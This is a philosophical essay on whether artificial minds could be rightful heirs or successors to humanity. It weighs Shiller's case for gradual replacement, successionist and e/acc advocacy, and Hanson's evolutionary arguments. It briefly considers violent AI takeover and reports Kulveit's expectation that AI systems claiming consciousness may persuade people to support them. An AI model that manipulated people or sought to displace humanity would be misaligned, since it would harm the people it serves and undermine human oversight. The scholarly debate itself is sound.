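A connection to us may still be necessary. The alien is kind and thoughtful, but it has inherited nothing from us. Even if its music happened to match Bach's note for note, Bach's work would not have been passed on. If the alien then found our archive, learned the languages and began to teach the songs to its children, it would become an heir of a sort, although we did not make it. The connection that matters here is that something passes from us to the heir. A mind can inherit from us by being built or by learning, but the sand counter shows that we can also build a mind that inherits nothing that matters.

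It is harder to say how much of our outlook an heir must share. Requiring a perfect match would be too strict, since few people today wish their ancestors had made sure that nobody ever gave up slavery. Schwitzgebel and Garza's principle of freedom also rules out creating minds that cannot question the values they are given. But successors who kept our markets and law courts and cared nothing for affection, beauty or curiosity would seem to share too little with us to count as heirs. An heir probably has to care about some of the things we care about and be able to question the rest.

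Consciousness matters most in the case of the keeper of culture. The keeper performs the *St Matthew Passion* every evening in an empty hall, and nobody hears it. If things have value only when somebody experiences or appreciates them, these performances, like the unread archive, have no value in themselves. The keeper could still have enormous instrumental value if conscious beings might one day enter the hall. Someone who thinks practices are valuable even when nobody experiences them could call the keeper an heir, but would have to explain why a perfect musical box playing for ever would not be nearly as good.

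These cases suggest that an heir of humanity is a conscious being that has received something valuable from us and cares enough about it to carry it on. The adopted child qualifies, as does the emulated brain if it is conscious, and the alien once it has studied the archive.

Not everyone requires a successor to be an heir in this sense. On the total view, the alien is as good a successor before it opens the archive as afterwards. Anyone who values humanity as a particular thing with its own history will require more, and perhaps human bodies as well. Scheffler's chain of generations falls between these views, since a mind that we made and raised would extend the chain in one sense and break it in another. Whether any heir may replace humanity, rather than live alongside it, is a separate question.

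### Copies

Created minds could also affect the claim that growth matters for its own sake. Suppose an emulated physicist, whose welfare is 80, makes a million copies of herself. If the copies live as well as she does, then on the total view they add 80 million units of value. But if they all think the same thoughts, humanity has gained no new heir to its physics, just as printing more copies of a textbook adds nothing to its contents. If they work on different problems, they may soon achieve much more than she could have alone.

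Schwitzgebel and Garza suspect that copying changes the value of each life too. If a person splits into five, and one of the five is killed ten minutes later, this seems less tragic than the death of someone who was never copied. They also imagine a mind that splits into a million on 1 November. Each copy applies for unemployment benefit and votes the next day, and on 3 November they all merge back into a single mind with a million benefits. Anyone who wants humanity's creations to multiply has to say what counts as one more of them, because a mind like this would be one individual on some days and a million on others.

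### Doubt about consciousness

A conscious heir and an unconscious keeper of culture might behave exactly alike. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that people respond to superficial signs. After watching a cute robot called ASIMO dance and play football at Disneyland, Schwitzgebel thought he would be very reluctant to shoot it, although he did not believe it could feel anything. A boxy machine with a rich inner life might get much less sympathy. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore recommend that designers avoid making AIs whose moral status is unclear, and build other AIs so that people's reactions to them fit their actual status.

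In his Notre Dame talk, Schwitzgebel says that if we give rights to machines that don't deserve them, we will sometimes sacrifice human lives for "empty shells", but if we deny rights to machines that do deserve them, we will do something morally equivalent to slavery and murder. He thinks one of these disasters will probably happen.

Caution can require assuming that a machine is conscious when deciding how to treat it, but not when deciding whether it can succeed humanity. If a machine has a 50% chance of being conscious, there is a strong reason to treat it well, because it may be able to suffer. There is also a strong reason not to rely on it as humanity's only heir, because it is equally likely to experience nothing.

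## Whether better successors could justify the end of humanity

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once we can design artificial beings that we know are conscious, and whose lives would be significantly better than ours and need fewer resources, we should arrange our own gradual extinction and leave the resources to them. Shiller bases this on how well they would live and does not require them to be our heirs.

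### Shiller's premises

Shiller assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds like natural ones in every morally relevant way, so that they could fall in love, write novels or enjoy a beautiful theorem. He also assumes that we could fairly easily leave our own faults out of them. Evolution shaped us to survive rather than to live well, so we age, fall ill, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly. Designers who started afresh could avoid most of this.

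Shiller's main moral premise is that we should make later generations much better off whenever this would require comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. He defends it by comparing it with a principle that few people reject, that we should not make ourselves better off when this would make future generations worse off by far more. The community that chose the Risky Policy violated this second principle, even though its choice was worse for nobody. The view that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them does not justify accepting only the second principle, because a choice that determines who will exist leaves no particular person better or worse off. It only determines whether the people who do exist live well or badly. Shiller adds that nearly every long-term policy has some bad effects, so hardly any would be permissible if good effects could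 not make up for them.

People who are neutral about whether more happy people are created can still care how well future people live, so their neutrality gives them little reason to reject this argument. If the future could be inhabited by either humans or happier artificial beings, the artificial beings' greater happiness seems to be a reason to prefer them.

Shiller compares the choice to one that parents might face. Julian Savulescu has argued that parents should select the possible child they expect to have the best life. Shiller thinks it makes no moral difference that the best-off child would be made of silicon. His case is stronger because human bodies need food, land and space, and the same resources might support more artificial beings. Suppose the resources that support 10 billion people at welfare 80 could support 50 billion artificial beings at welfare 95. Total welfare would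 rise from 800 billion to 4,750 billion and average welfare from 80 to 95, so the replacement would be better on both the total and average views, even though they differ on population growth.

Shiller rules out force and suicide, and expects humanity to end gradually, with each generation smaller than the last. He says this would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do, but not that we are obliged to do it or that anyone should be barred from having children. The last people need not be lonely, since they would have their artificial successors for company.

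### Imperfection, improvement and variety

Shiller grants that life might be worse without difficulties to overcome, but replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever difficulties are good for them. Shiller adds that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had the right amount of misery, and that nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later.

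We might improve human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller expects repairing human bodies, which nobody designed for repair, to be harder than building new ones, and even perfected humans would need farmland. These objections apply less to emulated human minds, which would need no farmland and might preserve much of what people value about humanity.

Humans also add variety to the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than people do, and that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety. He also grants that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

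This concession weakens his conclusion more than he acknowledges. If the Earth can support 10 billion people, keeping 10,000 would use about a millionth of its resources. Giving up that millionth would add almost nothing to the successors' welfare. So the argument supports a much smaller human population, but it supports extinction only if humanity's survival has practically no value of its own. Someone who thinks, like Frick, that humanity is worth preserving could accept nearly all of Shiller's argument and still want those communities to last.

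Shiller says that sceptics may treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They might deny that we could ever know an artificial mind was conscious, that anything could replace what is valuable in us, or that we owe much to future generations. He also mentions a stronger thesis, that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial beings, and finds it about as plausible. By the same reasoning, the successors should make way if they could design still happier beings, and so should every later kind that could be improved on.

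### Dwindling, coexistence and takeover

People who discuss successors often leave open whether humanity would dwindle peacefully, live alongside artificial beings, or die in a violent takeover.

| What happens | Does humanity end? | Who could complain? |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful dwindling | Yes, over generations | Nobody living, if everyone freely agrees |
| Coexistence | Not necessarily | Whoever gets an unfair share |
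| Violent takeover | Yes | Everyone the successors kill |

*How consent and rights bear on three ways of giving way to successors.*

Consent matters most if humanity is to end by dwindling, and it is hard to get. If 95% of eight billion people chose to have no children, 400 million would still want humanity to go on. The majority could not consent for them, though the 400 million could not force anyone else to have children either. If everyone remains free to reproduce, humanity ends only when a whole generation declines to have children. Until then, some people will keep having children, and Shiller's proposal leads to our successors coexisting with a small human population.

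Those children would have no say in the decline. They might grow up with few friends their own age in towns where the schools and theatres had closed. Shiller calls for replacement only if the burden on us is comparatively small, and these hardships are part of that burden.

Coexistence does not require anyone to disappear, but it raises questions of fairness. If artificial beings have moral status, it would be wrong for humans to keep everything for themselves or for artificial beings to take everything by force. Even without force, artificial beings might become so much more productive than humans that they acquire nearly all the land and energy through ordinary trade. Humanity could then dwindle because people could no longer afford children. Few people would call that outcome voluntary, even though nobody would have broken a contract.

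### Whether anyone is replaceable

Anyone who thinks good results could justify a violent takeover has to treat existing people as replaceable. Peter Singer introduced this idea for animals that aren't self-aware. He thought it could be permissible to kill such an animal painlessly if one replaced it with another whose life would contain at least as much good as the first would have had. He later accepted the same for newborn infants, but not for persons, who know that they have a future and want to live.

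Jeff McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, agrees with Singer that persons are not replaceable, but rejects his explanation. Singer compared a new preference to a debt, and satisfying the preference to merely paying it off. On that view, creating people whose preferences will be satisfied cannot make up for frustrating someone's wish to live. McMahan objects that we all begin life with no desires, so if satisfying each new desire only paid off a debt, it would never make anyone's life good. Singer can add that lives also contain pleasure, love and knowledge, but then enough of these in new lives might outweigh one person's wish to go on living.

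On McMahan's own account, the strength of someone's interest in a future benefit depends on how good the benefit will be and how closely her present mind is connected to the mind she will have when she receives it. An adult has memories and plans that connect her strongly to her future, while a newborn has almost none. McMahan also thinks we have substantially stronger reason to satisfy an existing interest than to provide the same benefit by creating someone new.

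This does not make persons irreplaceable if there are enough successors. Suppose that a reason of the first kind is ten times as strong. Killing a woman with forty good years left then counts as a loss of 400, and creating someone who will have eighty good years counts as a gain of 80, so creating six such people would more than make up for her death. McMahan recognises this problem, and it is one reason he rejects utilitarianism. He thinks there are constraints against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it, and that good results do not ordinarily override these constraints.

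He does not think the constraints are absolute, so a successionist could say that a trillion blissful successors would override them. But the usual examples of overriding such a constraint involve saving other people from disaster. Successors who are never made don't suffer a disaster, so they don't need saving. Their happiness might make the world better without making it permissible to kill people to bring it about.

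McMahan's constraints do not apply to peaceful dwindling, because nobody dies early. His comparison of two kinds of choice is more relevant. Parfit thought that the reason to create someone who would live to 80, instead of someone else who would live to 60, is as strong as the reason to save a 60-year-old who would then live to 80. McMahan contrasts this with a choice between saving a 20-year-old, who would then live to 80, and creating a new person who would live to 60. Either option provides sixty years of good life, but he finds it hard to believe that the reason to create is as strong as the reason to save. A choice between the next generation of humans and an equally large generation of artificial beings is more like Parfit's case, since neither generation exists yet.

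So the claim that better lives justify replacement is much more plausible about who comes next than about who may stay alive. Even then, replacement affects the interests of living people. A couple who have always wanted a daughter might not accept an artificial one as a substitute. If many people feel this way, the living would lose more than a little through replacement, and Shiller's main premise does not apply.

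### Keeping what we have

Many people would think a museum had made a mistake if it sold its Vermeer to buy ten new pictures, even if the new pictures were better. G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. He says people can value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to them, and not just for the amount or type of value in it. He also thinks we must accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our wishes.

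Each of these could be a reason to resist replacement. The first is close to Frick's reason for preserving humanity, and the second is a form of partiality. The third goes beyond these two, because someone who accepts human nature as given may want to cure diseases without thinking that she ought to discard the species if she finds a better design.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes Cohen's bias as non-absolute, so it does not rule out every replacement. According to Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, Cohen declined to say how far we should honour the bias when it conflicts with other truths. Without some idea of its weight, we cannot tell whether it would stop Shiller's replacement or only delay it.

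A bias toward humanity can protect it against slightly better successors, but not against vastly better ones. Suppose human lives would produce 800 units of value per century and successors' lives 1,200. If humanity's survival adds a one-time bonus of 10,000 units, the successors' advantage of 400 units per century cancels it after 25 centuries. Shiller thinks that a lasting utopia gives us a stronger reason to replace ourselves because the advantages keep accumulating. If each unit of value in human lives instead counts as 1.6 units, human lives count for 1,280 units per century and the successors never catch up. But successors who produced 1,300 units would then be preferable from the start. To protect humanity against vastly better successors too, defenders of the bias would have to make the strong claim that survival outranks everything else, so that no gain could justify replacement.

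Critics may also suspect that the bias is only a side effect of love. Parents would not swap their son for a happier child, but this may show that love makes them partial, not that the swap would be bad in itself. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, uses attachment to justify the bias. He argues that we become attached to things that make up part of our lives, and have a reason to favour them because severing attachments is painful. That explains why it would be wrong to take humanity's future away from people who care about it. But it gives little reason to resist a decline that nobody minded, and people who grew attached to artificial companions would have the same kind of reason to keep them.

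Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating properties such as historical significance as sources of final value. On this view, an old picture may be more valuable than it looks, so we need no special bias to explain why we should keep it. Applying this view to humanity would raise the standard that successors had to meet, but we could still weigh humanity's value against theirs, and successors that continued our history might share some of its significance.

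*Warrants to conserve* (2021) proposes that certain properties of valuable things directly warrant conserving them, without any bias towards the status quo. Suppose the capacities for reason and love are such properties. Artificial beings could have them too, but nobody can conserve beings that do not yet exist. This consideration therefore favours humanity until successors exist, and then counts equally against destroying them to make room for more humans.

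Cohen's conservatism also counts less against changing humanity than against ending it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, consider whether it raises a new challenge to technologies that enhance people. Humanity can presumably survive longer lives and better memories, as a cathedral can survive a new roof and even a new spire. Many small changes might eventually amount to a replacement, but at each stage people could ask whether what they valued was still there.

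### The human prejudice

Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He thought the universe has no point of view from which human beings could be especially important, but that they matter especially to one another and that this needs no outside approval. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who come to know us well and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Williams thought that if some humans argued for the aliens' plan, we could properly ask which side they were on.

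Singer and others call this sort of preference speciesism, by analogy with racism. Shiller also thinks that our attachment to our own existence biases us in favour of our sex, subculture, race or species, and that we should try to set these biases aside. Williams objected to the analogy with racism. He argued that racists rarely treat a person's race as a complete reason for treating him worse, and usually add false claims about intelligence or character to make the discrimination seem reasonable. In his view, people who help a stranger because "she's a human being" don't rely on such claims.

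But a preference is not justified merely because it doesn't rest on false beliefs. A racist who gave up every false belief and simply preferred his own race would still be a racist. Singer also pointed out that people ask "Which side are you on?" in wars and racial conflicts, often to silence anyone who doubts that their own side is right.

Williams's position is easier to defend if we separate loyalty from moral status. Like the mother who saves her own child first, someone could agree that an artificial mind has every right a human has and still hope there will be humans in 2300. Racism usually involves denying people equal status, and this hope does not.

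The analogy with racism still has some force, because hoping that one's own race will continue is objectionable even if one wishes nobody harm. Hoping that one's language will continue is not objectionable, perhaps because a language has songs, jokes and ways of thinking that its speakers have reason to value, whereas a race as such has nothing comparable. The human species seems to fall somewhere in between. Birth, ageing, hunger and sex shape what people care about much more deeply than skin colour does, so a world without human bodies might lose a whole way of life. A preference for human DNA alone, by contrast, is much more like a preference for a race. And if the way of life is what deserves loyalty, successors who could share it would have a claim to that loyalty too.

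The violence in Williams's example also strengthens our reaction to it. Suppose the aliens harmed nobody and asked us to have no more children, to make room for theirs. Refusing would still seem reasonable, but those who agreed would no longer look like traitors helping an invader.

How large a gain to others must be to outweigh loyalty depends on whether those others already exist. Parents are entitled to refuse to swap their daughter for a happier child, no matter how much happier, but it would be wrong for them to let a neighbour's children starve to buy her a piano. People are similarly entitled to refuse to create artificial successors, even blissful ones, because refusing deprives no one. But once such beings exist and need energy to stay alive, loyalty to humanity does not justify keeping all the energy for ourselves.

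### Who wants a successor

A small movement now holds that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial minds to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), a report by Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wants people to create a "worthy successor", an artificial intelligence so far beyond us that we would want it to replace us. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and suggests that if artificial minds could carry the flame further and experience bliss we cannot imagine, we should let them.

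The comparison makes continuing humanity sound like keeping a worn-out tool. It works only if all value lies in the flame, which someone who cherishes humanity as a particular thing would deny, and only if the successor is conscious. One researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it was okay if no humans survived, because AI systems learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. But the unconscious keeper of culture has also absorbed everything humans wrote, and it has none of the experiences that Faggella values.

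Others at the symposium hoped for an outcome short of humanity's end. Transhumanists want technology to improve the human species, and a biologist wanted people to merge with AI, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, an interview with Joe Carlsmith on Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, has a title that describes a civilisation that could still include humans. The word "successor" can therefore cover coexistence, merger and extinction, and someone can welcome coexistence without welcoming extinction.

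Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a related movement that began in 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wants people to develop advanced AI as fast as possible and writes that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Samuel reports that the investor Marc Andreessen called e/acc thinkers his "patron saints" and that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile.

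These gestures are weak evidence that either man wants humanity to end. Andreessen has also written that we "will always be the masters of technology", which is nearly the opposite of successionism. Samuel considers successionism highly influential, and people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to the symposium, but their attendance does not show that they or their employers agree with its organiser. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore reports on an essay by David A. Price, who calls technologists with such views "cheerful apocalyptics". We cannot infer from the nickname or the symposium how many technologists hold these views.

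The former congressman Brad Carson told the symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Samuel is also a critic, but she thinks defending humans exactly as they are is not enough, because people have always changed themselves, for example through farming. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This supports Williams's loyalty to humanity, but a successionist can reply that a happy artificial mind's life would be valuable to that mind. Samuel's principle permits us to take our own side, but it doesn't show that a world of such minds would be worse.

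### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit offers a psychological explanation of successionism's appeal. He treats ideas as competing for attention and belief, and argues that an idea can succeed because it relieves a painful tension. People who build AI may believe that it could end in catastrophe but also want to think of themselves as good. They may be sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, afraid of extinction, anxious to be on the winning side, and used to thinking of technology as progress. Successionism relieves all these tensions by presenting a possible catastrophe as a noble achievement and the people who build AI as heroes.

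Kulveit thinks people form the idea that better successors could justify the end of humanity from familiar attitudes and arguments, such as contempt for human cruelty, campaigns to extend moral concern, the description of machines as our children, and claims that history is moving in one direction. He also expects AI systems to help spread the idea, since those that claim to be conscious may win sympathy and persuade people to support them.

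The explanation is plausible for some AI developers, but Kulveit does not test it by asking them how they came to their views. Many people may never have felt the tension he describes. Readers can also assess the premises of Shiller's argument without knowing his motives.

A correct account of why people believe something does not show that the belief is false. A patient may believe that a lump is harmless because the thought comforts her, and the lump may still be harmless. But her motive makes her confidence poor evidence that it is. Similarly, if successionism would spread among AI developers whether or not it was true, its popularity among them is poor evidence for it. The same applies to its opponents, since people have an obvious motive to think their own kind irreplaceable. A commenter on Kulveit's post objects that one could write a similar account of concern about AI safety, and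 that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments.

Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous. He argues that people often defend the modest claim that some succession might one day be good, then treat it as support for whatever succession is likely to happen if nobody intervenes. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so he expects that a replacement would happen mainly through force or trickery. He also thinks that humanity could become much wiser, and should do so before making a decision it may be unable to reverse.

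Little would be lost by waiting, because the successors could still flourish for billions of years afterwards. Bostrom put safety before speed for the same reason. A successionist can reply that humanity might destroy itself first and leave no successor. A risk of 1% per century, for example, would add up to nearly 10% over a thousand years. But a hasty handover is also risky, since the machines might not be conscious.

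## The argument from natural selection

Robin Hanson, who counts AIs among our descendants, thinks that over many generations the values that remain are those whose holders leave descendants or win converts, whether or not those values are right. From this he draws a prediction about what our descendants will want, advice for anyone who wants something to last, and a suggestion about what each of us should see as our core aim. Only the suggestion would make having descendants an ultimate value, and it could be wrong even if the prediction and the advice are right.

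### What our descendants will want

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson starts from the premise that evolution selects for creatures whose behavior leads to more descendants in the long run. In the environment where it evolved, a creature with a brain will act roughly as if it had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants, even if it doesn't actually want them. A reed warbler, for example, feeds any chick that gapes in its nest, and the chick is usually its own. Humans have what Hanson calls "a big mess of opaque habits and desires", which worked well enough for our ancestors.

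Such habits can fail when the surroundings change. The desire for sex reliably led to children until people had contraception. A creature that knowingly wanted descendants could work out what to do in each new situation, so Hanson expects it to do better than rivals that rely on habit. He concludes that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will probably know that they value having more descendants. He thinks this applies to artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and under any form of government. If a state decides who may reproduce, for example, selection will favour people who are good at winning the state's approval, but they will want it as a means to having descendants.

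The argument is doubtful where it infers that people selected to act as if they wanted descendants will want them directly. A father who loves his daughter for her own sake may raise her better than one who values her as a way to continue his line. Hanson says elsewhere that it can make sense for a culture to stay committed to its moral principles even when it could gain by betraying them. If such commitments help people leave descendants, selection may preserve love and honesty as ends in themselves. It is safer to predict only that our descendants will behave in ways that produce descendants, whatever their aims.

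Even the stronger form of the argument concerns only what our descendants will value. Hanson accepts that someone may be content to pursue her current values and not care about winning at evolution, but he warns that people like her will have less and less influence. If she builds a useful bridge and, as a result, leaves fewer descendants who would do such things, he asks whether civilisation is really better off with more such acts today and fewer in the future. Sometimes it clearly is. Isaac Newton had no children, and it is hard to believe that physics would have gained if he had spent his time raising them.

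### Births and converts

Differences in birth rates can greatly change how common a value is, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose two groups start out the same size. One values large families and grows by 5% each generation, while the other prefers small families and shrinks by 10%. After twenty generations, or about five centuries, the small-family group makes up about 4% of the total.

If 20% of the large-family group's children join the other group in each generation, the large-family group multiplies by 1.05 × 0.80 = 0.84 per generation. It then shrinks faster than the small-family group would without converts.

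| Children who leave the large-family group | Large-family group | Small-family group | Small-family share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | 0.12 | 4% |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.59 | 65% |
| 20% | 0.03 | 0.44 | 93% |

*Size of each group after twenty generations, if each starts at 1.*

The large-family group's share falls towards zero if more than about 14% of its children leave. If 10% leave, its share settles at about 30%, because the people who leave keep joining the small-family group.

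People can convert others to their values because culture does not pass only from parents to children. In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, Vallinder explains that people also learn from other adults and from their peers, and tend to copy successful or prestigious people. He cites Eric Kaufmann's argument that groups such as the Amish and Haredi Jews are growing because they have many children and keep most of them, though a later assessment found that growth may be slowing in some of these groups. Vallinder also cites an estimate that the Roman world had 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and 34 million in AD 350, or growth of about 40% per decade. Christians probably had more children than their neighbours, but at that rate a population more than doubles every 25 years, so much of the growth must have come from conversion.

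Hanson replies to those who rely on persuasion that it can eventually fail. He imagines someone whose actions spread the colour purple. If the other traits that lead her to promote purple are reproducing less than their rivals, purple will eventually decline too. The model partly supports him. When 20% of the large-family group's children leave, the small-family group makes up a growing share of a population that has fallen to less than a quarter of its original size. A sect with the large-family group's birth rate that lost only 2% of its children would grow by about 3% per generation. If it started as 1% of the population, it would make up nearly half after forty generations. But that is about a thousand years, and birth rates and patterns of conversion are unlikely to stay fixed for so long.

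### Advice for anyone who wants something to last

Natural selection matters even to people who have no wish to win at it. Hanson argues in *Neo Social Darwinism* that to promote something long after your death, you have to promote things now that will either last until then or lead to other things that do. Natural selection is our main account of what lasts and why, so understanding it can help you pursue almost any long-term goal.

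Suppose a woman wants people to play chess in 2500. She could try to live until then, bury a chess set with instructions, or set up a trust, but Hanson thinks such methods have little influence over long periods. She might do better to found a chess movement, but movements compete for members, so she would be taking part in cultural evolution. Hanson adds that the people most likely to promote chess in the future are people like her, so a common strategy is to make sure there are more of them.

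This is good advice, but it does not always favour having children. Benedictine monks have passed on their way of life for nearly fifteen hundred years without having any. They do, however, depend on other people's children, as the small-family group does. A chess lover whose own children find the game boring should probably teach the neighbours' children instead.

Hanson admits that his advice treats selection only as a means and leaves people's ultimate ends open. But he says that people are bad at telling powerful means from ultimate ends, so evolving well will "seem a lot like an ultimate end" to those who follow the advice. He may be right about how it will seem, but they would be mistaking a means for an end, as Langton's miser does with money.

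The advice is of no use to someone who does not care what happens after her death. Hanson compares her to a drug addict who seeks pleasure now although it will probably kill him within months. But the addict gives up years of his own life, while she gives up nothing of hers. She is therefore making a mistake only if the distant future matters whether or not she cares about it, and the comparison does not show that it does.

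The title of Hanson's essay recalls the "social Darwinism" of people who applied evolutionary reasoning to colonisation, race laws and forced sterilisation. Hanson argues that such reasoning does not obviously support war, racism or genocide, since aggressors risk retaliation and their victims might have been more useful as allies, but he says he cannot guarantee that it never will. Anyone who thinks genocide would be wrong even if it succeeded must therefore have a reason other than natural selection, and that reason will also limit what they may do to help their own values survive.

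### Cultural drift

Hanson has more recently warned that modern culture is failing to adapt. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a blog post whose author interviewed him, sets out the thesis. Cultures stay well adapted only if there are enough different ones, if badly adapted ones die out, and if none of them changes too fast for selection to correct its mistakes. Hanson thinks these conditions still hold for technology and business practices, which individuals can easily vary, but no longer hold for norms that whole societies share. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single elite world culture. Peace and wealth keep this culture going whatever its faults, while activists change it for reasons that mostly have nothing to do with adaptation. (Vallinder uses "cultural drift" in a different sense, for random changes in which traits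 people happen to copy.)

Hanson sees falling birth rates as the main symptom. According to the blog post, he predicts that population will fall, innovation will stop in 50 to 100 years, and the descendants of insular groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, will take centuries to build a new civilisation.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose perspective this is a problem. If the Amish replace a culture that has too few children, selection is working as usual and humanity survives. The losses Hanson mentions, such as liberal values and innovation, are losses by the standards of the disappearing culture. Hanson replied in a comment that this is the point, because we value things about our culture that will vanish if a very different one replaces it. He said that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to stop Christian culture from replacing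 it, and that he describes our culture from the outside so that people notice the threat.

This makes the thesis coherent, but only by giving up any suggestion that better-adapted cultures are better. A Roman who loved the old gods had reason to regret Christianity's success, but that success did not show he was wrong to love them. So the thesis of cultural drift is a special case of Hanson's advice. It is a warning to people who already value their heritage that they may lose it.

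*Considerations on Cultural Drift* also suggests that the reasoning may be circular. We want to save parts of our culture that selection would remove, but resisting selection is what is destroying the culture. The difficulty is real, but it is not a contradiction if people care about some parts more than others. A Roman might have given up the gladiators to save the libraries. A culture could still change so much to survive that it loses everything its members wanted to save.

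The forecast itself is doubtful. Hanson expects innovation to stop because economic models link the supply of new ideas to the number of people, but Charles Jones, whose model he cites, says his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think that universities and other institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going but doubts that it will arrive in time, a view the blog post calls quite pessimistic. Even if such AI does arrive in time, the machines' own culture might drift.

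### From what lasts to what is good

David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. "Values that favour descendants will prevail" is a claim about what will be. To conclude that these values are good, we need a further premise, such as that whatever lasts is good. That premise is very hard to believe. Vallinder describes how a ruler might use advanced AI, which does not age or die, to keep a totalitarian state in power indefinitely. Even if the state's values outlasted all others, that would not make them any better.

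A more cautious premise is that lasting is evidence of being good. In physics, success is some evidence of truth, because engineers with false beliefs about steel build bridges that fall down. A commenter on *Neo Social Darwinism* suggests that moral truth could be as independent of evolution as physics is, even though cultures learn about both by evolving. But we would still need a reason to expect true values to win. Vallinder's list of the ways groups compete includes violent conflict, which the side with more soldiers often wins, and survival in hostile conditions, which norms of sharing and care can improve. The success of a group's values may therefore be slight evidence for kindness to its members, but it would equally be evidence for ferocity towards outsiders.

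In *Principia Ethica*, Moore used a test of meaning, known as the open question argument, to argue that goodness is not the same as any natural property. It would be silly to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. But one can sensibly ask whether a practice that produces more descendants is good, so "good" does not mean "produces more descendants". Evolutionary ethics was one of the argument's original targets.

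Hanson replies that the objection applies equally to any other specific claim about where moral value lies. He is right, since we can also sensibly ask whether happiness is good, and utilitarians do not conclude that it isn't. Two terms can also differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do. But this reply only puts reproduction on an equal footing with happiness. Utilitarians can support their view by pointing out that misery seems bad to anyone who feels it. A defender of reproduction needs a comparable reason, and the fact that reproducers will prevail is not one.

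### Debunking reproduction too

Evolution can also raise doubts about our values. Citrini (2022), in *Moorean Metaethics and Evolutionary Metaethics*, traces these arguments back to Moore, whose book unintentionally prompted philosophers to look for alternatives to moral realism, the view that moral truths do not depend on our attitudes. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the arguments with a borrowed thought experiment. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true by luck, but you no longer have any justification for it. If natural selection gave us our values regardless of whether they were true, we may likewise have no justification for them.

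In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) aims this argument at realists. She points out that a creature that saw danger to its life as a reason for doing something, or kinship as a reason to do harm, would run off cliffs and attack its young. Selection therefore strongly favoured creatures that valued their own survival and their offspring. Realists have to say how this influence relates to moral truth. If the two are unrelated, our values could be mostly right only by an extraordinary coincidence. If realists say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths, they are making a scientific claim, and Street thinks it is a poor one. We can explain why parents who cared for their children left more descendants without supposing that they had detected a truth.

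The judgment that we should help our offspring is among those that natural selection explains best. If an evolutionary origin discredits a value, this judgment is among the most clearly discredited, so nobody can consistently use the argument to dismiss love of music as an accident of evolution while keeping reproduction as the one real value.

The argument may also affect the opening case. Our ancestors were people who wanted descendants, which may be why some people feel that the contented last generation loses something. But selection most obviously explains concern for one's own family, not for strangers in 2300. Dale and Saad report that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think evolution undercuts egoistic values but not impartial benevolence. If they are right, debunking threatens the impersonal value of future good lives less than it threatens partiality towards our own line.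 A defender of debunking can reply that culture also evolves, and that societies whose members cared about posterity may have lasted longer.

None of this shows that survival is worthless. Street concludes that value depends on our attitudes, so people who care about posterity may have reason to protect it. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) considers a single normative claim and argues that realists can answer Street whether that claim is true or false. Dale and Saad call debunking arguments extremely controversial, partly because some philosophers think such arguments would discredit too many other beliefs.

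### Every accident or none

Hanson comes closest to making reproduction an ultimate value in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*. He says that our values suit the situations we normally face but are little guide in very strange ones. To extend our values to strange situations, he says, we have to decide which of the influences that shaped us to embrace and which to treat as errors, much as a scientist fitting a curve to scattered measurements has to decide which are noise.

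At one extreme, you could accept every influence on you as part of who you are, however random. This would include a preference for blue that began when you chose a blue coat only because the shop was badly lit. At the other extreme, you could see yourself as a product of the natural selection of genes and culture, whose core aim is to go on winning. You would then treat anything about you that will not help your descendants succeed as an error to correct. Hanson sees no satisfactory principle for choosing a position in between. He finds it hard to accept every accident, so he is drawn towards winning, and he asks what other principled options there are.

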